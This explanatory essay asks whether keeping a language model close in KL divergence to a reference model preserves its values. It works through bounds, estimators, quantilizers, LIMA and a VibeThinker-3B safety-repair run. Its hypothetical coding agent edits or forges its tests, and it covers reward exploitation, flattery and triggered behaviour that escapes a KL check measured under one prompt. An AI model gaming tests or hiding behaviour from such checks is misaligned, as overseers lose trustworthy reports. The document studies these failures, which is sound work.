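# Does staying close to the base model preserve a language model's values, or only its style?

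## What "close to the base model" means and what would count as keeping its values

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Developers turn it into an assistant or an agent through several stages of training, and in some of those stages they penalise the model for drifting from a frozen copy of an earlier version. They measure the drift by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Some researchers take a small KL as a sign that training has changed the model's style but left its character largely intact. Others answer that a model can acquire a new goal while its KL stays small. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing which earlier version the copy is, how the KL is calculated, and what "values" could mean for a text predictor.

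### From text predictor to assistant

A base model is the result of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. It will continue a recipe, a court judgment or an argument, but it hasn't yet been trained to answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on the same prediction task, using a much smaller set of example answers, until it replies to questions.

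In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes the training answers itself, and training raises the probability of the ones that score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program does the scoring. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) describe the standard case in *A Comedy of Estimators*, in which the reward is 1 if the answer extracted from the model's solution matches the known answer to a mathematics problem, and 0 otherwise. RL researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible next action or token a probability.

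### How KL measures drift

In a simple example, only two words, "tea" and "coffee", can follow a prompt. The reference model, the frozen copy, gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the new model gives "tea" 0.9 and "coffee" 0.1. The natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one is 0.59 for "tea" and −1.61 for "coffee". The KL is the average of these two values, weighted by the new model's probabilities: 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.37 nats. A nat is about 1.44 bits. The KL is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities.

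Because the average is weighted by the new model's outputs, an option that the new model has abandoned drops out of it. If the reference model outputs "coffee" 5% of the time and the new model never does, the KL is only 0.05 nats. If the new model always outputs "coffee", the KL is 3 nats. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, attributes a failure in its own experiments to this asymmetry. A model can collapse onto a few shortcut solutions with only a small KL penalty if the reference model already produced them sometimes. Similarly, if an assistant raises an objection in one conversation out of twenty, training can remove the objection altogether with a KL of only 0.05 nats. Averaging over the reference model's outputs instead gives the forward KL, which would be infinite in that case. The penalty in RL normally averages over the new model's outputs, and "KL" here refers to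 that version unless stated otherwise.

For a whole response the drift adds up token by token. The logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, each taken given the text before it, so for a prompt *x* and a response *y*

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\Big]$$

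where π is the new policy and π_ref the reference. Each term in the sum is a per-token drift, and the total is the whole-response KL. Nobody can average over every possible response, so developers estimate the total from samples. A total of one nat over a hundred tokens may mean a hundredth of a nat at every position. It may also mean a single position where the new model is certain of a word to which the reference gave 37%, with no change anywhere else. The total is the same, and whether that one word was "however" or "delete" makes no difference to it.

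### The penalised objective and its optimum

RL with a KL penalty looks for the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where *r* is the reward and β sets the price of drift. With β at zero, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the objective makes no reference to the starting model at all.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) showed that under pure reward maximisation, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They call this distribution collapse. A forum post based on the paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, gives the example of a model whose reward is 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". The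 trained model repeats the word as often as it can, even though one mention earns the full reward.

The penalty changes the optimum. Since *r* equals β log exp(*r*/β), one can move the reward inside the logarithm, and the objective turns into a constant minus β times the KL from π to one particular distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

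KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so this distribution is the best policy. Its probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then divided by *Z* so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reference model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and an elaborate one 10% of the time, with rewards of 0 and 1, the elaborate answer's probability rises to 23% at β = 1 and 99.96% at β = 0.1.

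Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior, the reference updated on the assumption that its outputs should score well. Training then approximates this posterior, which is a form of variational inference. This reading is the best theoretical case that a penalised model keeps something of its origins. Where the reward does not distinguish between two responses, their relative odds at the optimum are exactly what they were in the reference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, notes that a response with zero probability in the reference also has zero probability at the optimum. However, a standard language model gives hardly anything a probability of exactly zero.

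How reassuring this is depends on β and the reward. The odds between two responses change by a factor of exp(reward difference/β), so at β = 0.05 a reward advantage of 0.2 multiplies them by about 55. Korbak and colleagues caution that a policy can exploit the reward model, which is only a proxy for what people want, and that their account does not explain some regularities seen in real RLHF runs. The formula also describes the end point of ideal training, and developers usually stop well before reaching it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which uses the Bayesian reading as part of a safety strategy, concedes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the KL reaches a threshold.

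### Two anchors under one name

In RLHF, the frozen copy that training stays close to is usually a model that has already been fine-tuned, not the raw text predictor that "base model" suggests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the SFT model as the common choice, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that it is most often the instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from RL. Such a model already follows instructions and favors certain kinds of reply. Ordinary SFT has no penalty for moving away from the base model, so a small KL divergence from the SFT model is compatible with any amount of change between the base model and the assistant.

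Papers do not always use "base model" to mean the raw predictor. Shah and colleagues write that the initial base model is their reference in every experiment, but one of the two models in their main comparison is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. By "base" they mean the model their own training started from. Here, "base model" always means the raw predictor, and "reference model" means whichever model drift is measured from.

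The reference model may also change during training. *ARMOR* describes a phase in which the current best model becomes the reference, so that the penalty does not pull the policy back toward a weaker earlier model. With repeated resets, the policy can move far from the first model even if each round changes it only a little. For example, a behaviour with probability 1% could double in each of six rounds until it reaches 64%, with the reference reset after every round. The KL for each round is at most 0.22 nats, and the six rounds sum to 0.36, but the KL measured from the first model is 2.3 nats, because KL does not add up across successive models. Some developers avoid this problem by keeping the reference fixed. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) also trains in rounds, but always computes the penalty against the initial model.

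### Whose values a base model has

The text in a pretraining corpus comes from nurses, swindlers, novelists and people arguing about football. To predict it well, a model has to give reasonable probability to what all of them write, including fraudulent emails. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025) describes the pretraining loss as a forward KL divergence from the data to the model, which pushes the model to cover everything in the data. So a base model has no single set of values to keep. It continues a text as the likely writer would, whether that is a nurse or a swindler.

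So "keeping the base model's values" might mean at least two things. One is keeping the mixture, with every kind of writer about as likely as before. Hardly anyone wants this from an assistant, and Korbak and colleagues start by objecting that pretrained models reproduce the offensiveness, bias and dishonesty of their data. The other is keeping only the decent writers among those whose text the model can already continue, with training merely selecting them. This is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that later training mainly selects a format or style for abilities that pretraining supplied.

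A model can switch to always writing as one kind of writer while staying close to the base model in KL divergence. Suppose the base model's responses to a prompt are a mixture in which one kind of writer accounts for 1%. A new model that always writes as that kind has a KL divergence from the base model of at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, for the whole response, however long it is. Over 500 tokens, that is less than 0.01 nats per token. The bound is the same whether the writer is honest or dishonest. This is a simplification, since a network is not literally a mixture of authors, and training can produce behavior that no author in the corpus ever showed. But it explains why the "prior" in the Bayesian reading offers less protection than the word suggests. In that reading, reward acts as evidence, so if flattery earns reward slightly more easily than honesty does, the reward is evidence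 for the flattering writer.

"Keeping its values" has a clearer meaning when the reference model is an assistant. SFT and earlier RL have already narrowed the mixture, so one can ask whether that assistant's stable tendencies survive further training.

### Telling style, values and goals apart

Style here means features of wording, tone and layout that could change without changing what the model brings about. Values are stable tendencies to favour some outcomes over others, including in situations that training did not contain. A goal is an outcome that a model steers towards over many steps. These definitions are useful only if an experiment could tell style, values and goals apart, and a coding agent is a convenient subject for one. Suppose people ask the agent to repair a program until it passes its tests, and after RL the agent behaves differently from its reference model.

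To check whether only the style has changed, an experimenter can reword all of the new agent's messages in the reference model's style and leave its actions unchanged. If the difference between the two agents disappears, it was a difference in style. Rewording won't remove a difference in actions, such as the new agent editing the tests where the reference model edited the program.

Editing the tests could still be a habit confined to that situation. A change in values should also show up elsewhere, so the experimenter gives both models choices unlike anything in the training, such as whether to report a failed laboratory measurement or tell a client that a deadline has been missed. The experimenter should vary the wording, format and language while keeping the outcomes at stake the same. A consistent new preference for looking successful over being truthful would count as a changed value.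 The line between a broad habit and a value is partly a matter of convention, and no number of test situations can remove all doubt.

The way to test for a goal is to block the agent's usual route to the outcome, for example by making the test file read-only. An agent with a habit of editing tests will probably fail at the edit and go back to working on the program, while an agent that steers towards a passing mark may replace the software that runs the tests or forge its output. Reaching one outcome by several different routes is much better evidence of a goal than taking the same route many times.

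To relate this to KL, the experimenter needs a comparison model whose training changed only its style, for instance by teaching it to write in a chatty tone, and which has the same KL from the same reference on the same prompts as the model being tested. If one model has kept its values and the other has not, KL was not measuring values. The prompts need to be chosen as carefully as the models, because a KL measured on coding tasks is an average over those tasks and doesn't show how the model's behavior has changed in the letter to the client.

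### The hope and the objection

*How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, raises this question. It starts from an old worry that powerful optimisers find solutions which score well but which nobody wanted. For example, a system told to get a grandmother out of a burning building might blow the building up. The author has the impression that such failures were common in the game-playing systems of the 2010s and have been uncommon in language models. One possible explanation is the objectives used in modern RL, which have increasingly limited how far each update can shift the probabilities of actions. If training rewards carrying the grandmother out by the front door, the model should not turn to explosives unless something similar has worked for it before. The author hopes that the trend will continue and asks what early signs would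 show it breaking.

Its author also acknowledges that the methods limit change in the distribution over actions, while the aim is to limit change in the distribution over outcomes. The argument has another gap, because limiting the size of each update does not limit the total distance from a "known good base". Each update is measured from the current model, which moves, just as a reference that resets every round does. If the base is a raw predictor, it is also doubtful that the base is known to be good.

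A reply to the post disputes the hope, arguing that the penalty works mostly at the level of sentences. On this view, it stops the model from producing gibberish and, at a high enough setting, forces natural English, but does little to constrain long-term plans or preferences. The reply suggests that a model can still exploit its reward blatantly after "long beautiful paragraphs" that lead up to it naturally.

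Both sides argue from intuition, without an experiment. The objection fits how the KL is calculated, because a few tokens can determine a plan and the sum gives those tokens no special weight. But the reply goes too far if it means that the penalty applies only within sentences. The whole-response KL covers every token, including those that state or execute a plan, and a plan that the reference model would almost never have adopted incurs a large penalty at the point where the model adopts it. It remains unclear how rare bad plans are under a given reference model in the situations that matter.

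Commenters on the Korbak post had earlier disagreed along similar lines. One thought that staying close to the original distribution felt like "more of a hack", and that developers should work out what they care about and optimise for it. Another thought closeness was very important, because human feedback on hard questions may never be good enough to optimise without restraint. Korbak's side of the discussion attributed the disagreement to different goals for the model. Staying close to human text is valuable in itself if the goal is a model of human text, but it may only be a means to an end if the goal is a decision-maker that acts in the world.

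### Who still uses the penalty

Lambert reports that, as of 2026, a KL penalty to a reference model remains the most popular way to restrain RLHF training. Developers of reasoning models and agents have largely dropped it. *Post-Training Recipe Evolution and Advice*, by Lambert, lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, Magistral and Skywork OR-1 among the 2025 systems trained using RLVR without the penalty (β = 0). It adds that DAPO, a widely used training method, omits the penalty to let models explore during long chains of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 kept it. The usual justification for dropping the penalty is that a checkable answer is much harder to exploit than a reward model's score, so training needs less restraint. This argument concerns scores on mathematics and code and doesn't address what else the training may change.

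Developers of agents that use tools have also dropped the penalty. GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model, was trained without it "to accelerate RL improvement". According to Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Moonshot AI's Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert's group found with its terminal agent TMax that a small penalty made training collapses milder but lowered the reward, and settled on zero. These developers instead control the gap between the model in training and the slightly older copy that generates its practice runs. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a rule under which training ignores a token if the two copies' probabilities for it differ by more than a set ratio. This keeps the learning stable but doesn't limit how far the model ends up from where it began. GLM-5's last stage does pull the model towards earlier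 checkpoints to recover lost skills, but those checkpoints are also products of SFT and RL. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) likewise describes a final stage that minimises a KL, in this case to a set of specialist models trained by SFT and RL.

Some recent papers still use the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies its strength by subject, making it weak or absent for mathematics. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) found that it barely affected a small model's final scores and kept it for stability. *GUI-Libra* (2026) reports a stronger effect for agents that operate a computer's graphical interface. Removing the penalty sharply reduced the variety of the model's outputs and made offline test scores a worse guide to success on live tasks. The multi-agent paper with the fixed anchor applies its penalty only to tokens that the reward pushes neither up nor down, so it protects behaviour that the reward does not affect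 and lets the rest change.

Even a stated penalty may not have the effect its formula implies. Shah and colleagues examined the common ways of coding it and found that one of them, adding the plain log ratio directly to the training loss, has no effect on the gradient on average. The version used in the popular method GRPO does affect the gradient, but not in the way that would minimise the intended KL. DeepSeek-V3.2 corrects this fault.

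Developers who train without a KL penalty can still log the KL. Lambert shows a run on the base model OLMo-2-7B with β set to zero, in which the reward climbs over about a million episodes while the KL to the starting model rises and then fluctuates. If the KL is small at the end of such a run, training produced that result without any term in the objective limiting the KL.

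## What a KL bound guarantees, worked through with numbers

If the KL divergence of a model's distribution over whole responses from the reference model's is at most K nats, then K limits how likely any particular kind of response can have become. This limit is looser than most people would guess.

### From a KL to the probability of one event

Take any yes-or-no property of a response, such as whether it contains working instructions for making a poison. The reference model produces such a response with probability *q*, the new model with probability *p*. Now sort all possible responses into two piles, those with the property and those without. The whole-response KL splits into two parts. One is the KL between the two-outcome distributions (*p*, 1 − *p*) and (*q*, 1 − *q*). The other is the average drift inside the piles, meaning any change in the relative odds of one poison recipe against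 another, or of one harmless reply against another. Drift inside the piles cannot be negative, so

$$K\;\ge\;p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This is a case of the data processing inequality, which says that grouping outcomes together never increases KL. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models with their own best solutions to mathematics problems, uses the same formula to find the least KL that a given improvement requires. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, raising its success rate to one half requires a KL of at least about 2.8 nats on that problem, whatever the training method.

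To find what a given K permits, we fix *q* and find the largest *p* that satisfies the inequality. The table shows the results for events at three levels of rarity.

| Whole-response KL | 1 in 1,000 under the reference | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.82% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 1 nat | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 5 nats | 80% | 41% | 27% |

At a KL bound of 0.01 nats, an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model can become nearly 1,600 times as likely. At 1 nat, it can happen in 9.5% of responses, and an event a thousand times rarer can still happen in 5.9%. Rarity under the reference gives little protection because raising a rare event's probability from *q* to *p* takes roughly *p* × ln(1/*q*) nats, and the logarithm grows slowly as *q* shrinks. Making the one-in-a-million event certain takes 13.8 nats.

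No proof can lower these figures, because a policy can reach them exactly. It does so by multiplying the probability of every response in one pile by the same factor and scaling down the probabilities in the other pile by a common factor to compensate, which leaves no drift inside either pile. Whether training would find such a policy depends on the reward, and the theorems on reward seeking at low KL address that question.

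The bound also limits how much rarer a common event can become. If the reference model refuses a certain request 99% of the time, a KL of 1 nat on that request allows the refusal rate to fall as low as 64%.

The same inequality applies to the outcomes of an agent's actions as well as its text, provided the environment responds to the same text in the same way whichever model wrote it. For example, it bounds the probability that an agent deletes a customer's database, with K summed over every token the agent produces in the episode. This partly answers the worry that the penalty restrains actions while people care about outcomes, but the limit is weak over long episodes. Fifty thousand tokens at 0.001 nats each add up to 50 nats, and about 14 nats is enough for the bound to allow a one-in-a-million event to become certain.

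A KL bound limits change only relative to the reference model. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026), a paper on adapting models that control robots, points out that limiting how far the policy drifts does not limit collisions or force without further assumptions about the robot, its controller and its surroundings. A KL bound can cap how much more often the new policy hits something than the old one did, but to know how often the new policy might hit something, you also need the old policy's collision rate.

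### Pinsker's inequality

A simpler bound does without *q*. Pinsker's inequality states that for every event

$$|p-q|\le\sqrt{K/2}$$

with K in nats. A KL of 0.01 allows a change of at most 7 percentage points in the probability of anything, 0.1 allows 22 points, and 1 allows 71. From 2 nats upwards the inequality allows 100 points and excludes nothing.

Pinsker's bound is much weaker than the two-outcome formula for rare events. At 0.01 nats, Pinsker allows the probability of a one-in-a-million event to rise to 7%, while the two-outcome formula allows at most 0.16%. The two bounds are nearly equal for an event with probability near 50%. Pinsker also applies to averages, so if K is the mean KL over a set of prompts, the event's mean probability over those prompts changes by at most √(K/2).

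### The VibeThinker-3B run

VibeThinker-3B is a small open model tuned for reasoning. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) found that it helped with harmful requests more often than Qwen2.5-3B, the model its developers had started from. One of the researchers' attempts to repair it used the RL method GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.04). The reference was a frozen copy of the released VibeThinker-3B, so the penalty kept the model close to the version they were trying to repair.

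The training run used 800 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, graded the responses, rewarding refusals of the harmful requests and useful answers to the harmless ones. Throughout training, a safety system prompt before each request instructed the model to decide first whether the request was safe, then refuse if it wasn't and help if it was. The researchers removed this prompt for the test because people who download an open model may not add one.

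In the training log, the mean per-token KL estimate stayed below about 0.0019 nats. In plain chat, the model gave eight responses to each of 200 harmful prompts, and the judge marked 247 of the 1,600 responses unsafe before training (15.4%) and 244 after it (15.3%). These figures are not enough to conclude that the model hardly moved and therefore behaved as before.

Other measurements make that conclusion doubtful. The unsafe rate rose slightly on one of the two benchmarks and fell slightly on the other. Both changes are within the noise, but Latif and colleagues warn against taking the combined figure as evidence of an unchanged policy. On 200 competition mathematics problems, the number solved fell from 186 to 176. Only the original model solved 16 of the problems, and only the trained model solved 6 others, a split that chance would produce about one time in twenty. The trained model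 never gave a final answer to 14 of the 16 problems that only the original solved. Over the whole set it left 49 problems without a final answer, compared with 23 to 26 for the other models, so at least part of the decline came from failing to finish. The logged KL could not have shown this, because it was measured on safety prompts and simple instructions.

The logged drift of 0.0019 nats is an average per token, and responses averaged 748 tokens at the start of the run and 793 at the end. Latif and colleagues do not add up the drift over a response, so this report estimates it from their logged averages. About 750 tokens at 0.0019 nats each give 1.4 nats per response. By Pinsker's inequality, the unsafe rate could then have changed by up to √(1.4/2), or 84 percentage points. The two-outcome formula, which accounts for the starting rate of 15.4%, allows any unsafe rate from 0 to 91%.

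Even a tiny per-token KL therefore allows almost any unsafe rate, so the bound is not the reason the unsafe rate stayed the same.

### A bound holds only for the prompts behind it

The 1.4 nats were measured on responses to a request preceded by the safety prompt, whereas the test used the request alone. Latif and colleagues point out that applying Pinsker's inequality to plain chat would require a KL bound measured in plain chat, which the training penalty did not supply. In principle, a model could match the reference exactly whenever the safety prompt is present, giving it a training KL of zero, and still do anything at all when the prompt is absent. Experiments with triggers produce models that come close to this.

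A real network uses the same weights in both contexts, and what it learns in one usually carries over somewhat to the other. How much carries over has to be measured. The same paper gives an example using ESPG, a method that tries random changes to the weights, moves towards those that score well, and keeps pulling the weights back towards their starting values. ESPG training also used the safety prompt. It cut the unsafe rate in plain chat to 9.9%, and the model still solved 185 of the mathematics problems. GRPO earned a higher reward during training, but only ESPG's gain remained when the prompt was removed. The two runs used different training requests and very different numbers of responses, and each method was run only once, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

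The paper also explains why the penalty can miss large changes inside the model. For a small change *u* in the weights, the KL averaged over the training prompts is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,u^{\top}F\,u$$

where *F*, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the output probabilities on those prompts are to each direction of change in the weights. Suppose a model had only two weights, with sensitivities of 100 and 0.001. Moving the first by 0.1 costs half a nat. Moving the second by the same amount costs 0.000005 nats, a hundred thousand times less, so the penalty leaves it practically free.

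A weight may affect responses in plain chat but have almost no effect on responses that follow a safety prompt. A KL measured under the safety prompt will barely change when that weight changes. The more uniform the training prompts are, the more directions in weight space are likely to behave this way, though Latif and colleagues did not measure any in VibeThinker-3B.

The pull in ESPG treats every direction in weight space alike. It has the advantage of not depending on a choice of prompts, but it does depend on how the network is parameterised. It also guarantees no more about behaviour than the KL does. Turning a limit on the weights into a limit on the unsafe rate requires knowing how fast the unsafe rate can change as the weights move, which the researchers did not estimate. They add that any bound of this type restricts improvement as much as deterioration. This matters for a reference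 model that is unsafe 15% of the time.

### Rare prompts disappear in the average

Suppose a model matches its reference on 9,999 of 10,000 prompts and has a KL divergence of 20 nats on the remaining one. Twenty nats is enough to turn a response with a probability of two in a billion into a certainty. The average KL divergence over all the prompts is 0.002 nats.

The event bound still holds here. Across all prompts, the response now occurs once in 10,000 conversations, which an average KL of 0.002 nats permits. But a user who sends the one prompt that triggers the response gets it every time. If the model handles a million conversations a day, the response occurs in a hundred of them. A developer who checks the KL on a thousand randomly chosen prompts has about a 90% chance of missing that prompt and measuring a KL of exactly zero.

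One remedy is to replace the single average with a separate KL budget for each example. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), which deals with fine-tuning that erodes a model's safety training, sets tight budgets for high-risk requests and loose ones for ordinary requests. In practice, the method gives each example two weights, one on learning the new answer and one on the KL to the original model, and the ratio between them sets the strength of the penalty for that example. This gives the most protection where a developer expects trouble. It doesn't help with a harmful request that looks harmless, because the request would get a low risk estimate and therefore a loose budget. Enough pressure from the training examples can also outweigh even a strong penalty.

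*ThinkSafe* (2026) trains a reasoning model on refusals that the model wrote itself when an added instruction told it to refuse. One variant does the opposite of *Learning to Stay Safe* and adds a KL term only on harmless requests. With the small model Qwen3-0.6B, this term lowered the combined rate of harmful responses and needless refusals from 29.7% to 26.4% and raised average reasoning accuracy from 44.0% to 45.5%. Each choice suits its reference model. The reference in *Learning to Stay Safe* already handles dangerous requests well, so staying close preserves that behavior, whereas *ThinkSafe* aims to replace its reference's answers to such requests. It therefore makes sense to check whether a small KL on dangerous requests is desirable before asking how small it is.

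### The number in the log

The calculations so far used a known KL, but developers only have estimates from samples. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) examines the usual estimators.

The simplest estimate of KL averages the log ratio over responses from the new model, and it is correct on average. In the earlier tea and coffee example, where the true KL is 0.37 nats, a single sample gives 0.59 if the model writes "tea" and −1.61 if it writes "coffee". An estimate from a small batch can therefore be negative, even though the true KL never is.

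Many training libraries therefore use another estimator, which goes by the name k3. With *r* as the reference's probability for the sampled token divided by the new model's, it is

$$k_3=r-1-\ln r$$

This estimate is never negative and is also right on average. Developers often prefer it because they believe it fluctuates less than the plain log ratio. Amini and colleagues show that this isn't guaranteed and that the estimate's variance can be unbounded. In the tea example, it fluctuates slightly more.

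A k3 log can badly understate drift when training has almost removed something the reference model used to do, such as raising an objection. Suppose the reference model writes "coffee" 5% of the time and "tea" otherwise, while the new model writes "coffee" one time in a million. The true KL is 0.051 nats. k3 is 0.0013 whenever the new model writes "tea" and about 50,000 when it writes "coffee". Its average over unlimited samples is correct, but its average over a few thousand tokens will almost certainly be about a fortieth of the true KL. The plain log ratio gives 0.051 on nearly every sample.

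Amini and colleagues propose calculating the exact KL at each position in a sampled response, instead of estimating it from the one token that was sampled there. This takes little extra computation, because both models have already computed a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The estimate is still right on average, and its variance is never higher than that of the plain log ratio. In a test with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that they fine-tuned to write favourable film reviews, it gave much steadier values. The estimate still depends on which responses are sampled. If the model drifts only after an opening that it writes once in 100,000 responses, a thousand samples will usually miss the drift.

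Another problem with the VibeThinker log is that the run sampled its responses from a different distribution than the one in the KL formula. It sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which sharpens the probabilities, and excluded the least likely tokens, which make up roughly the last 5% of the probability. The formula used the unsharpened probabilities. Latif and colleagues describe the logged value as a diagnostic, not an unbiased estimate. The sum of 1.4 nats could therefore be too high or too low.

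Logs also differ in their units. Sample code by Lambert adds up the log ratios over a response, while the VibeThinker log averages them over tokens. With responses of 750 tokens, the summed KL from the reference would be 750 times the averaged KL for the same run.

Even with a correct log, the penalty in GRPO does not minimise the intended KL. Shah and colleagues attribute this to using the k3 estimator directly in the training loss, which yields the gradient of the forward KL at each token. The quantity a developer sees in the log may therefore differ from the one that training reduces. Putting k3 in the reward was worse in their experiments, and training collapsed partly or completely at every penalty strength they tried. Putting the plain log ratio in the reward gave the correct gradient and the best results.

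### Capping the ratio itself

An average can be small even when one of the ratios in it is very large. An older proposal in AI safety, the "quantilizer", limits the ratio directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, announced Jessica Taylor's paper on quantilizers in 2015, and it appeared the following year. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as starting from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely each one is. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top 10% or 1%, instead of taking the best.

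The guarantee follows from the definition of a quantilizer in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction *f* divides the base probability of each action above the cut-off by *f*, gives actions below it probability zero, and splits the remaining probability among actions exactly at the cut-off. No action can therefore become more than 1/*f* times as likely as it was. With *f* = 0.1, the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster can rise to at most one in 100,000.

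The KL of this quantilizer from its base distribution is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. If we knew only that a policy's KL was 2.3 nats, the two-outcome bound would allow the same disaster a probability as high as 20%. That is about 20,000 times the quantilizer's worst case, even though the two policies have the same KL from the base.

The cap also limits expected harm. Taylor proved that the expected harm from relying on a top-10% quantilizer is at most ten times that from relying on the base distribution, and at most a hundred times for a top-1% quantilizer. This holds however harmful the worst action is, provided that harm is never negative. A limit on average KL gives no such multiple. If a disaster has a base probability of one in a million and does a million units of harm, its expected harm under the base is one unit. At 1 nat, its expected harm under the new model can be 95,000 units, and the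 figure is higher still for a rarer and proportionately worse disaster. A quantilizer also applies its cap to each decision separately, so a large change on one prompt can't be averaged away by thousands of unchanged ones.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the appeal with a heap of apples. If one apple in a large heap is rotten, picking one at random is very likely safe, even if nobody inspects it. Choosing the apple that scores best on a flawed test might select the rotten one.

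A tenfold cap gives no protection against harmful things that the base distribution does often. If a human engineer skips the backup one time in ten, a top-10% quantilizer can skip it every time, and will if skipping scores well. The cap also doesn't preserve a balance of good and bad side effects. If half the base actions do unmeasured harm and the other half do equal unmeasured good, the base does no net harm, but a quantilizer that keeps the top half may keep only the harmful actions. MIRI notes that the method depends strongly on the choice of base distribution and that Taylor found it performs badly in repeated games. Caps also multiply over a series of decisions, so ten decisions with a tenfold cap on each allow a particular sequence to become ten billion times as likely.

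Much RL training of language models uses something like such a cap. The clipping rule in GRPO and its relatives removes the incentive to raise or lower a token's probability by more than about 20% in one update. But it measures each change from the latest policy, so it has the same weakness as a reference that resets every round. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* shows that if a policy shifts by the same small amount in the same direction at every step, the KL from the starting point grows with the square of the number of steps. A hundred steps of 0.0001 nats each therefore produce a total KL of 1 nat. In the VibeThinker run, the clipping never took effect because each batch of responses was used for only one update.

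Drawing ten responses from the reference model and returning the one with the highest score caps how much more likely any response can become. A given response can be returned only if it is among the ten, so on every prompt its probability is at most ten times what it was under the reference. Each answer takes ten times the computation, so developers often train a model to imitate the winning responses instead. The trained model loses the guarantee, because the cap comes from the sampling procedure and imitation training doesn't enforce it on prompts outside the training set.

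## Comparing base and chat models token by token

KL divergence is a single number, so it doesn't show which words have changed. Researchers can find those words by comparing a base model with the chat model made from it and looking for where their predictions differ. The best-known comparison found few such words, and many of them were words like "Hello" and "However". People often cite it in support of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which was introduced with an experiment a few months earlier.

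### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment, the paper's term for training the model to be an assistant, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

To test this, the researchers trained a model called LIMA by fine-tuning Meta's base model LLaMa 65B on 1,000 prompts with answers. Three quarters came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote 200 more themselves and adapted 50 from a collection of standard language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant. The training used no reward model or RL. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts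 with those of other systems. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a model trained from the same base on 52,000 examples.

A thousand examples can't have taught the model most of what it knew about cooking, law or parenting, so the result is good evidence that most of this knowledge came from pretraining. It is weaker evidence that the model learned only a format from the examples. They came to about 750,000 tokens, roughly the length of *War and Peace*, and a text that long can teach a great deal about how to treat people.

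The safety results support the same conclusion. Only 13 of LIMA's training examples contained a toxic or malicious request, each with a full or partial refusal. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implied. Chen, Perin and colleagues later tested LIMA-style tuning on the smaller Llama-2-7B in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025). Tuning raised the share of dangerous requests that got a response with the worst harmfulness grade from 66% to 84%, whereas the share for Meta's own chat version was zero. Presumably the tuned model had learned to be helpful and was now helpful with these requests too. A model can therefore learn an assistant's manner without learning its refusals.

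### Where the base model would have written something else

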